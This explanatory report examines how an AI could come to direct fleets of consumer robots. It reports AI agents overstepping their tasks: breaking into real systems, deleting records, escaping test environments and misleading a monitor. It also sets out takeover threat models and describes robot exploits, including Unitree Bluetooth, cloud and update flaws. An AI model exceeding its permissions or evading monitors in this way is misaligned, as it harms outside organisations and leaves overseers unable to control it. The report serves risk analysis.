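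According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, operators wear virtual-reality headsets and steer the robot during sessions the owner schedules. They have to watch the room and guide the hands for the whole job, whereas a Waymo employee who confirms that a car may cross a junction can move on to another car within moments. Steering therefore takes roughly one person per active robot, but one person giving occasional advice can support many robots or cars.

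Staffing quickly becomes a problem as the fleet grows. 1X aims to make 10,000 robots at its new factory in the first year and more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. If each robot needed an hour of steering a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day for 10,000 robots, and 12,500 for 100,000. Steering 10,000 robots around the clock would take 42,000 people on 40-hour weeks.

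An operator also gets little housework done in an hour. In 2025 demonstrations, NEO took five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher and two minutes to fold a sweater. A commentary in The Robot Report nevertheless argues that 1X should embrace teleoperation and sell NEO as a way for people to do physical work from miles away. This could make the robots useful before their AI is ready, but 1X would have to keep hiring operators as it sold more robots.

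A fleet that relies on human operators is harder to misuse. A company that wanted 10,000 steered robots to do something harmful at the same moment would have to persuade or deceive about 10,000 people. Replacing the operators with AI saves their wages but also removes this check, because one model can run as thousands of copies that don't have to be persuaded separately.

Computing capacity limits how many robots can work at once. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics, the rival models ran on a single high-end graphics card. At one card per robot, a fleet of 10,000 would need 10,000 cards. Large AI data centres contain more processors than that, so an established AI company could probably find the capacity, but a small group that had broken into a robot maker might not.

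A fleet needs much less central computing if the cloud model only sets goals. If each decision occupied a processor for 160 milliseconds and each robot needed one decision every four seconds, the pace of Figure's dishwasher job, one processor could serve 25 robots. A fleet of 10,000 would need 400 processors, and a fleet of 100,000 would need 4,000. A more capable planner would need more processor time per decision, though data centres can reduce the work by processing several requests together.

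Each robot may supply some of the computing power. NEO contains a version of Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a powerful computer for robots, so its owner has already paid for hardware that could run the faster layers. An AI that controlled the update channel could also install a planning model on every robot, after which it would need little central computing.

### Should the AI run on the robot or in the cloud?

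Developers can increasingly choose whether a robot's AI runs on the robot or in the cloud. The survey *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists a version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot's own hardware, and SmolVLA, a model small enough to run in real time on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The cloud still has an advantage for larger models, because a data centre doesn't run on a battery and operators can replace its processors without touching the robots.

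Running the model in the cloud also lets the developer monitor its use, refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer who misuses it. If the developer loses control of the servers, the network operator may still be able to stop the robots by cutting their connection. But a single party or intruder can direct every robot that uses the model. An ordinary outage could also halt them all, and the robots may have to send the maker video from inside homes and workplaces.

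An on-board model keeps working in a basement or during a blackout, but it also gives the owner a copy of the AI. A skilled owner might remove its safety training, and the developer could not reliably recall the copy. This is a serious disadvantage if the main worry is misuse by owners, though one owner's tampering does not change anyone else's robots.

Running the AI model on the robot does not spread control among the owners if the maker can still replace the model at will. A fleet with on-board AI and automatic updates may be the hardest to stop, because one party can change every robot and the robots can then keep working without a connection. Suppose a hostile update made such a fleet reject all further updates. Cutting the network would not stop the robots, and the maker could no longer send a fix. People would have to use the robots' emergency stops or wait for their batteries to run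 down.

In a hybrid design, a controller trained to work with old plans can keep operating through a short interruption, but its plan becomes less useful as the scene changes. Designers can limit how long the robot runs without a connection before it stops safely. A longer limit makes the robot more dependable in a building with poor reception, but also lets it act for longer after someone deliberately cuts the link.

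Owners would have more control if robots installed updates only with their consent. A malicious update would then spread more slowly, and some owners might hear about it before accepting it. But fixes would also spread more slowly. DJI closed its main security hole within days because it did not have to wait for thousands of people to approve the fix, which some might never have done.

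## What security flaws have been found in robots on sale?

Between March 2025 and August 2026, security researchers found several ways to take full control of robots made by Unitree. Some flaws exposed one robot or those nearby, and others exposed every robot connected to a service. An intruder who has to be near each robot cannot easily command a fleet.

### The remote-access service in the Go1

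In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access program. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the official disclosure by the Austin hacker group AHA!, explains that the program started whenever the dog did and created a tunnel, a private connection that can get past the firewall of a home or office. Anyone with a valid key to the service could take complete control of a connected dog and reach other computers on its network.

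According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who came across a public web service could, without a key, see where the robot dogs were and watch live video from those online. If the owner had not changed the factory password, an intruder could also steer the dog. Makris and Finisterre tested the flaw only on each other's dogs, but found that some dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon might have been exposed at some point.

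The researchers identified 1,900 connected dogs, according to the House China Select Committee's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth, Secretary Lutnick, and Chairman Carr* (2025). That would probably be a large share of all Go1s, since Unitree sold only 2,403 robot dogs of all models in 2022. Unitree says very few were online. The two claims could both be true if the researchers counted dogs that had ever connected and Unitree counted those online at one moment.

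The researchers raised their suspicions with Unitree on Twitter in December 2023. They published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company the next day. Unitree cancelled the key within three days of publication and shut down the service on 29 March.

### Was it a deliberate backdoor?

In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree calls the service a vulnerability and denies that it was a backdoor. The company says it provided the service so that customers could steer their robot dogs remotely, left the files where any owner could find them, and described the risks in a service agreement. It also says a Go1 stays offline unless its owner connects it. It blames hackers for illegally obtaining the key, which an outside cloud company managed.

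Parts of this defence are weak. To find the files, owners had to log in to the dog's computer, and Unitree suggests they use the same factory password that made intrusion easy. A service agreement is a poor warning to people who don't know they have the service. Unitree also shares responsibility for the access the key gave, because it chose the outside company and installed its program. The point about staying offline is stronger, since even a program that starts whenever the dog is switched on can't connect to anything without the internet.

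There is little evidence that Unitree meant to spy. Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether the cause was intent or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". He and Finisterre used the word "backdoor" in their paper because Unitree ran the service without its customers' consent. But John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, called the service "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". His committee's letter quotes the researchers' argument about consent. The rest of its case concerns Unitree's links to the Chinese state and army, which could be a motive for spying but can't show what the service was for. In June 2026, while promoting a bill against robot imports, Moolenaar said that Chinese robots "contain backdoors", according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026).

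Carelessness seems more likely than spying, because a spy would have little reason to let strangers watch the same cameras without a password. But anyone with the key could control the robot dogs, whatever Unitree had intended.

### UniPwn and infection between robots

Makris and Finisterre published another flaw, which they named UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. These robots use Bluetooth to help a new owner connect them to wifi. Unitree built the same encryption keys into all of them, and their software didn't properly check the information it received during setup. Anyone within Bluetooth range could therefore gain full control of the robot's computer.

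The flaw affected so many models because they share software, which can leave robots with very different bodies open to the same attack. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cyber security agency, INCIBE, traces all of Unitree's robots to one original codebase, with separate main branches for the G1 and the Go2.

The researchers warned that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and infect them without human help, but the attack they published only restarted a robot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), another public record, lists a proof of concept and no real attacks. It also classes the attack as not automatable, which seems inconsistent with robots infecting each other. TechRadar cautioned that any spread would depend on the robots' settings, whether they had been patched and what their operators did.

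The spread would also depend on how close together the robots were. If most robots worked alone and each infected robot infected half a robot on average, one infection would reach an average of two robots in total, including the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each infected two others, the infection would keep growing until no uninfected robots were left within range. Rental companies could make this worse by bringing robots together for a show and then sending them to different places.

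The researchers contacted Unitree about UniPwn in May 2025, but the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers made the flaw public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris says a malicious program could block new software without the owner noticing, so an update might not fix a robot that was already infected.

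Owners can reduce the risk themselves. In ZHAW's *How secure are robots?*, Jorge Pena Queralta, a roboticist at a Swiss university that owns a G1, says the university keeps the robot off the internet, locks it away and never uses its Bluetooth. He concludes that UniPwn does not affect it. But Bluetooth can stay on when nobody uses it, and he says that turning it off would mean removing the hardware or hacking into the robot, so the university's G1 may be safe mainly because strangers can't get near it.

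### What the G1 sends to China

Also in September 2025, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) described an audit of the G1 by the security company Alias Robotics. The auditors recorded ten minutes of outgoing data and found that the robot sent a report to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its user. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes long and covered the battery, the body's orientation, the force and temperature at each joint, and which software services were running.

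The team did not confirm that any sound or video left the robot. However, the summary of the full audit report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists "audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data" among what the robot transmitted. The shorter paper more cautiously describes camera and microphone channels inside the robot that someone could use for spying, and says the inspection was too limited to confirm such use.

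The paper's numbers don't settle this question. Reports of 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes come to about 1.3 megabytes a day, far too little for video. But the paper also gives a rate of about one megabit per second on the main connection, more than 8,000 times the rate of the reports. That could have been a short burst of traffic, but if it continued, the robot was sending much more than the team identified.

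Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also installed an AI agent on the G1 to look for a way into Unitree's servers. The servers rejected an anonymous login. The team prepared to log in with the robot's own credentials but stopped for ethical reasons, so they didn't establish whether one captured robot could give access to others.

Alias Robotics has an interest in alarming robot owners, since it develops the kind of AI-based defence that the paper recommends. It still calls the G1's security the most mature it has seen in a commercial robot. That praise is a little odd, because a table in the paper credits the G1 with having no secrets written into its software, although the audit found one key reused across the fleet. The G1 may have earned the verdict mostly because the security of other robots is poor.

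The team informed Unitree before publishing. In its statement of 29 September, Unitree also promised to deal with "network-related issues", which may or may not include the five-minute reports.

### Two routes into the G1 in 2026

Olivier Laflamme studied the G1 for about three months and published two ways to take full control of it on 27 August 2026. Both work on the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching, with software up to version 1.5.2. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), one of them requires a connection to the robot's own network and exploits a chatbot service that accepts files without checking them properly.

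The other route starts over Bluetooth, and until July 2026 it also relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service. Laflamme needed a key specific to each robot, which is a better design than the shared keys behind UniPwn. But the service would unlock a nearby robot's key for anyone with a free Unitree account, because it never checked whether they owned the robot. Laflamme warns that an intruder could spy through the robot, tamper with its AI models or disable its collision detection. He showed that one G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in the same room.

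Unitree added the ownership check to its servers in July, which protected G1s everywhere without any action by their owners. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that owners could still obtain the keys to their own robots, and that the Bluetooth faults in the robots remained when Laflamme published. So an intruder who stole the account of a company with many G1s might still have been able to attack them from close by. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

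Unitree responded much better than it had a year earlier. It fixed the cloud fault within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid him $5,000 for the two routes. He described working with its staff as close to ideal. One reason for the improvement may be that Unitree started building a dedicated security team in 2025.

### How many robots can one success reach?

Laflamme's Bluetooth route used a cloud service but still required the attacker, or an infected robot, to be nearby. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented *Skynet Starter Kit* at a hacker conference in Hamburg in December 2025. It described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet without being near it. They could watch through the robot's camera, use its speaker and control its computer.

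heise's *39C3* reports the researchers' claim that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s. This can't be right, because Unitree's prospectus records only 5,632 humanoids of all models sold from 2023 to 2025. The flaw therefore exposed a few thousand robots at most, and fewer if many owners kept theirs offline.

| Finding | Models | Access | Robots one success could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 service, March 2025 | Go1 | location, video, full control | every connected Go1, perhaps 1,900 |
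| UniPwn, September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | full control | those in Bluetooth range, and possibly others in turn |
| Alias Robotics audit, September 2025 | G1 | status reports to Unitree's servers | one robot for an intruder, though Unitree probably receives reports from all connected G1s |
| Cloud flaw, December 2025 | G1 | full control | every G1 on the internet |
| Laflamme's network route, August 2026 | G1 EDU | full control | one robot |
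| Laflamme's Bluetooth route, August 2026 | G1 EDU | full control | those in Bluetooth range, and possibly others in turn |

Flaws in a shared service expose the most robots, but the maker can fix them fastest. Unitree closed the Go1 service in eight days. Flaws inside the robots last longer because each machine needs new software, and some need new parts. Qu and colleagues also took control of a G1 through the radio link for its handheld controller, and Unitree told them it could fix that flaw only in the next generation of hardware.

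A weakness in software updates could be even more serious. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, covers all the robots that Unitree was selling in February 2026. Outsiders could undo the encryption on Unitree's updates, so someone could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. A proper digital signature would prevent this. But nobody had published a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, and an attacker would still have to deliver it to each robot or break into Unitree's servers.

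### How far does Unitree stand for the industry?

Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The number of published flaws is therefore a poor way to compare Unitree with a maker whose humanoids outsiders can't buy. A flaw in Unitree's cloud would give an attacker access to AgiBot's or Tesla's robots only if they used the same service or software.

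Expensive robots can have equally basic faults. The US Army has tested the Vision 60, an American robot dog, with a rifle. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-41108*, a 2025 flaw let an attacker pose as the robot's control tablet and take full control. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* reported three more flaws and no fix for any of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) describes one that let anyone on the robot's internal wifi see through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another let an attacker shut out the real operator, which would be especially dangerous on an armed robot. These attacks need access to the robot's local network, so each would normally reach only one robot.

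Boston Dynamics may do better on security. Its *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) publicly describes how the company protects its robot dog, and Qu and colleagues contrasted this openness with Unitree's approach. A maker's description of its own design is weaker evidence than an independent test, but it gives outsiders claims to check.

Shark's robot vacuums are the clearest example of how breaking into one robot can give access to many. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher extracted the digital certificate from one vacuum and used it to command another. The DJI flaw mainly exposed data, but this one allowed remote control. The researcher had bought both vacuums, but the certificate's permissions covered all Shark vacuums in the same Amazon cloud region. In one day he saw about 674,000 vacuums send the kind of reply linked to the command feature. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on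 its servers in July 2026.

A database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, covers many more products. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it holds 255 records specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of those flaws over a network without logging in or any action by the user. The group found confirmed fixes for 127, or about half, compared with 90 per cent for flaws in AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the share fixed could be higher. Even so, Unitree's carelessness looks fairly ordinary for the industry, and it may have recently fixed the G1 faster than average.

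### Has anyone attacked these robots outside research?

No one appears to have publicly reported a malicious takeover of a humanoid or robot dog outside research. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a 2025 review by Surve and colleagues that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids. The US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used does not include the Go1 flaw, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), or Laflamme's Bluetooth flaw, according to CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026).

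Unitree's statement about the Go1 probably does not contradict this. It describes hackers who changed programs on users' machines and gained control of them, but it names no victims and probably refers to the researchers' own tests.

The lack of known attacks is only modestly reassuring. An owner could easily miss an intruder who watched through the robot's cameras without interfering with its movements. Criminals have also had little to gain from attacking a few thousand humanoids, many of them in laboratories, but that could change as fleets grow.

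Attackers may also need less expertise than before. IOActive (2026), a security company that studied robot flaws nine years earlier, argues that robots used to be partly protected because attacking them required specialist knowledge, and that AI has removed this barrier. But the company profits from demand for security testing, and Laflamme's three months of work on the G1 suggest that a full takeover can still take a skilled person a long time.

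## How could an AI come to direct a civilian fleet?

An AI could come to direct a civilian fleet in four ways. A robot maker could give it the job, AI agents working at the maker could gain access to its update or fleet systems, an AI could break in from outside, or a person who already controls the fleet could hand it over. Security flaws like those in Unitree's robots matter mostly for a break-in, because an AI that gets the job from the maker doesn't need to exploit one.

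### A maker gives the AI the job

Companies that sell AI for robots want one model to run as many kinds of machine as possible. Bloomberg's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind aims to build an intelligence layer "that can be used by every robot". The company's latest robot model controls everything from tabletop arms to full humanoids, according to its *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) explains that the company's planning model can work with whatever model moves a particular robot. Any developer can use the planner over the internet, and Google DeepMind has published code that lets the planner direct a Spot robot. Parada names Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners.

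Other companies are selling similar services. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three robot models that became available through the cloud in October 2026 alone. General chat models have also become better at moving robots directly. The paper cites an NVIDIA test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than a leading robot foundation model, although it took about 285 times as long to make each decision.

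An AI could gain a large fleet this way only if makers put the same model in many robots, let it plan without a person approving each step, and missed a serious fault before the robots were in use. The whole industry seems unlikely to share a single planner soon, since Unitree is putting the largest share of its new investment into its own models and Figure also builds its own. But a maker that installs its own model in every robot it sells creates the same problem within its fleet.

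### One model in 10,000 bodies

Robots that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 10,000 robots does something dangerous on one day in 10,000. If the mistakes are independent, about one robot does something dangerous each day, and the maker can investigate while the others keep working. Now suppose the mistake is triggered by something that reaches every robot at once, such as a particular date, and the trigger occurs on one day in 10,000. The average is still one dangerous robot a day, but the fleet works normally for about 27 years on average before all 10,000 robots do something dangerous on the same day.

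Trials are also much less likely to reveal the shared fault. If the maker tests 100 robots for 100 days, it has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one independent mistake, but only a 1 per cent chance of encountering the shared trigger.

Most real faults fall between these extremes, because robots running the same model work in different rooms and see different things. Even correct behaviour can cause trouble when a whole fleet does it at once, as when Waymo's cars all sent requests for help during the San Francisco blackout.

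A wrong goal in the model that robots share could be more dangerous than an error that makes them all do much the same thing, such as reach for the wrong object, because each robot might do something different that served the goal. For example, one could hold a door while another carried something through. That would require a more capable model than today's robots have, but developers are already working on cooperation between robots. Hansen and Xu describe a humanoid and a two-armed machine handing work to each other under one planner.

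### Does safety training carry over to robots?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and most of that training is in text. If it worked just as well when a model controlled a robot, giving the model control of a fleet would be much less risky. The Physical AI Safety Institute doubts that it does, partly because of the test in which Claude photographed confidential material.

That test is weaker evidence than it first appears. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had several language models steer a small wheeled robot. They made each model believe that its battery was running low and its charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger if the model did something it shouldn't. A tester asked Claude Opus 4.1 to go to a colleague's desk and describe what it saw. Claude sent back a picture of an open laptop showing a document marked confidential.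 The institute concludes that Claude's refusals in text are a shallow restriction that can break down elsewhere. But Sharrock and colleagues caution that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential. Its message described the screen as an email inbox. GPT-5 withheld the picture but revealed where the laptop was.

One failure in the same experiments involved no bad intent. A model drove its robot towards some stairs to photograph them and warn the researchers, but it steered badly and the robot went over the edge.

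In a broader and more recent study, Zhu and colleagues gave six leading models 92 tasks with a simulated robot arm and 13 with a real one. In some tasks the model was supposed to refuse the instruction, and in others it had to notice a hazard, remember an earlier one or ignore a misleading note in the scene. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

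The models' harm rates ranged from 9 to 77 per cent. The highest figure, 76.92 per cent, equals ten in 13, so it probably comes from the small set of physical tasks. Zhu and colleagues also count potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand without dropping it. The rates therefore measure how often the models took unacceptable risks, and the models would have hurt people less often than that.

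Older models did badly too. According to *ARC* (2026), Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 test found that every major model of 2025 broke physical safety constraints at least 30 per cent of the time.

Some of the safety training clearly carries over. Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, gave Google DeepMind's planner a written set of safety rules and 1,121 hazardous instructions, each with a picture of the scene. The planner refused 846, about three-quarters. Zhu and colleagues even found that some models became too cautious to finish their work when people were near the real robot, although the same models had managed similar scenes in simulation.

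The refusals were fragile, however. Lin and colleagues edited one ordinary object into the picture and asked again. In 20.2 per cent of the 846 cases, at least one of the objects they tried reversed the refusal. Averaged over all tasks and objects, the reversal rate was 5.68 per cent, compared with 0.24 per cent when they repeated the question with the original picture. Objects chosen at random worked nearly as well as objects chosen for the task. Refusals were most fragile when the danger arose only from the combination of the instruction and the scene.

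This means that even if a robot refuses a bad instruction in the laboratory, others in the fleet could obey it in some homes. If someone sent the instruction to 10,000 robots that would normally refuse it, and each had one unfamiliar object in view, about 570 would comply at the average rate. This estimate is rough because the rate varies greatly between tasks and comes from edited pictures rather than real rooms.

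Text can also mislead robots. Alt and colleagues describe trials with real robots in which words on posters and bags bypassed the models' safety mechanisms, even when the lighting and viewing angle changed. Such an attack affects only the robots that see the text, so by itself it is a poor way to command a fleet.

Separate safety checks can reduce the danger. Zhu and colleagues had a fast AI model screen each instruction, each proposed movement and each step that would be hard to undo, such as pouring. Harm rates fell for all six planners, and four of them caused no harm on the real robot. But if each planner attempted the 13 tasks only once, its true harm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. Any type of harm the checking model failed to detect would also go undetected on every robot that used it. The planners in these tests were making mistakes or following misleading notes,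 whereas a planner with the wrong goal might look for ways around the checks.

Google DeepMind's planner can stop a humanoid when a person comes close and restart it once the area is clear. This should prevent some accidents, but it offers little protection against a fault in the planner itself, because the planner controls when the robot stops.

### AI agents inside a robot company

A robot maker that uses AI agents to write software or investigate faults has to give them some access to its systems. An agent could gain control of the fleet if it had, or found a way to get, permission to change the build server, approve updates or use the fleet-management software, and staff did not notice what it was doing. No robot maker appears to have reported such a case.

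The closest evidence comes from incidents in which AI companies' agents entered other organisations' systems while working on assigned tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents that occurred while Claude models were doing security exercises. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

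According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's incident began with an internal agent assigned to ordinary research on medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

| Agent | Task | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | security exercise | published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
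| Anthropic research model | security exercise | broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | security exercise | attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | security exercise | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| OpenAI internal agent | research on medical spending | entered the Medicare portal, read non-public data and created a test file |

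None of the systems in these accounts controlled a fleet of robots. The agents stayed within their assigned tasks and did not seek power for its own sake. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. It did find that the agents acted recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the targets were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

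An AI agent could cause serious trouble at a robot maker through recklessness alone. Suppose staff ask it to stop robots from getting stuck in one warehouse, and it finds it can change the settings of the whole fleet. It might do so because that is the quickest way to finish the job. It would then have changed the behaviour of thousands of robots without aiming to control them.

Clear limits on the task would help. Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that it was not authorised. But limits do not always work. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.

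A maker could also confine agents to an isolated system, keep them away from the key that signs updates and require two people to approve each release. Isolation can fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A second AI could monitor the agents, but their reasoning might mislead it. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

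### Breaking in from outside

To take over a fleet from outside, an AI would have to find a flaw in a system that commands many robots, exploit it, keep its access and then give the robots useful orders. Human researchers have already found and exploited such flaws in Unitree's cloud services. AI agents may be able to do the same, since in the incidents at Anthropic they broke into ordinary computer systems in runs of about 10 to 34 hours. The Mythos 5 case is the closest parallel to a robot fleet, because 15 systems installed the malicious package from a shared software source.

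Some of these incidents did not depend on a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. In November 2025, Anthropic also said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

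The Medicare case shows how long a break-in can go unnoticed. The agent entered the portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. An AI with that much time inside a robot maker's systems could learn a lot about the fleet. But the robots' owners would probably notice within minutes once it used them for something unusual.

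Getting into a system is much easier than running a fleet through it. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent in the Medicare breach had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An AI that took over a robot fleet would have to keep control while the maker tried to lock it out. DJI and Unitree both fixed serious flaws in their servers within days of learning how bad the flaws were or seeing them made public.

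AI companies can use cybersecurity filters to block some attacks before they start. The models in Anthropic's four incidents ran without the filters that protect its released products. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But such filters work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, so they would not stop a stolen copy or an AI that had taken over its developer's servers.

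### A person hands over the fleet

A person who already controls a fleet could deliberately put an AI in charge of it. An owner might want to save on wages, a government might order a manufacturer to cooperate, and a criminal who had broken into a fleet might need help to run it. Someone with a secret or harmful plan would have an especially strong reason to use AI, because human operators could refuse to help or reveal the plan.

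The AI might refuse too, but people are already trying to get around its refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to use Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 for purposes including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got the AI in commercial robots to break its safety rules for tasks such as deliberately colliding with people. A company that hosts the model could cut off a customer who did this, but would have much less power over a government that could order it to keep the service running.

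At first the person would still decide what the robots were for, so this would be human misuse rather than an AI acting on its own. That could change if the person could no longer check the AI's work. Someone who commands 10,000 robots through one model learns what the robots are doing mainly from that model's reports. If the model began to pursue a different goal, its reports could hide the change, and the person might have no staff left who could run the fleet without the model.

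### Which route needs the least?

The easiest way for an AI to gain control of a fleet would be for the maker to give it the job of directing the robots. An intruder needs a flaw and enough time to exploit it, and an agent inside the company has to exceed its permissions without anyone stopping it. A deliberate handover requires someone who controls a fleet and is willing to take the risk. A maker, by contrast, might adopt an AI planner just to make its robots more useful. The planner's commands would be authorised, so they should not set off security systems that look for intruders. Staff might treat the robots' strange behaviour as an ordinary fault and ask the same AI to fix it.

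An AI that controlled the robots would be dangerous only if it also had a serious fault, a wrong goal or a malicious user. A maker that gave an AI this control can take it back, because it knows which model is running, keeps records of the commands and can return to an older version. A planner that often hurt people would lose its customers long before it ran 100,000 robots, but an intruder could take over a fleet without first earning anyone's trust.

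This is a good reason to expect makers to catch frequent, visible faults, but a much weaker reason to expect them to catch a rare trigger shared by the whole fleet or a model that behaves well only during tests. Alt and colleagues expect advanced robot models to learn to recognise simulated tests, and realistic tests with physical robots are slow and expensive.

Makers are also likely to give an AI more authority as it proves useful. Suppose a maker lets its AI propose changes to the fleet's software, with an engineer reviewing each one, and one change in 1,000 is dangerous. There is a 61 per cent chance that the first 500 are all safe. After a run like that, the engineer might reasonably start approving changes without reading them closely. The AI would then in effect control the update channel without having hacked into it.

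## Would an AI that sought power need robots?

An AI that sought power could probably begin without robots, because it could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. Robots would matter more if it wanted to do things people would refuse to help with, or to manage without people altogether.

### The case that an AI could start without a body

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AIs could overthrow humanity, not whether they would want to. He assumes that they can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, are no cleverer than people, and cooperate with each other.

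The argument that an AI wouldn't need robots begins with how many copies of it could run. If training the first such AI takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second, the computing power used for training could run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack us using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

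People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without the risk of a shutdown. They might recruit human allies through lies, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent the property in their own names, so the authorities would see nothing unusual. Or the AIs might deceive the company that runs them into believing that its servers were doing profitable work.

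The number of copies is a rough estimate, based on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and on assumptions that fit human-level AI arriving early. But the argument would still hold with far fewer copies if they could get enough help from people.

In Karnofsky's account, AIs could start without bodies and acquire them later. From their headquarters, they would use manufacturing robots to build military equipment, and they might get people to make robots with hidden back doors.

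### Hiring people

AI agents can already hire people. The company Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also mishandled their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need.

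Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can recruit and direct workers when a real company supports it. An AI acting against its developer's wishes would need a human ally, a front company or a false identity to sign a lease and pay wages.

An AI could hire people through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 that lets AI agents pay people for tasks such as collecting a package or inspecting a shopfront. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, about 16 for every working humanoid robot in the world, though many of those people may never have done a job through the site.

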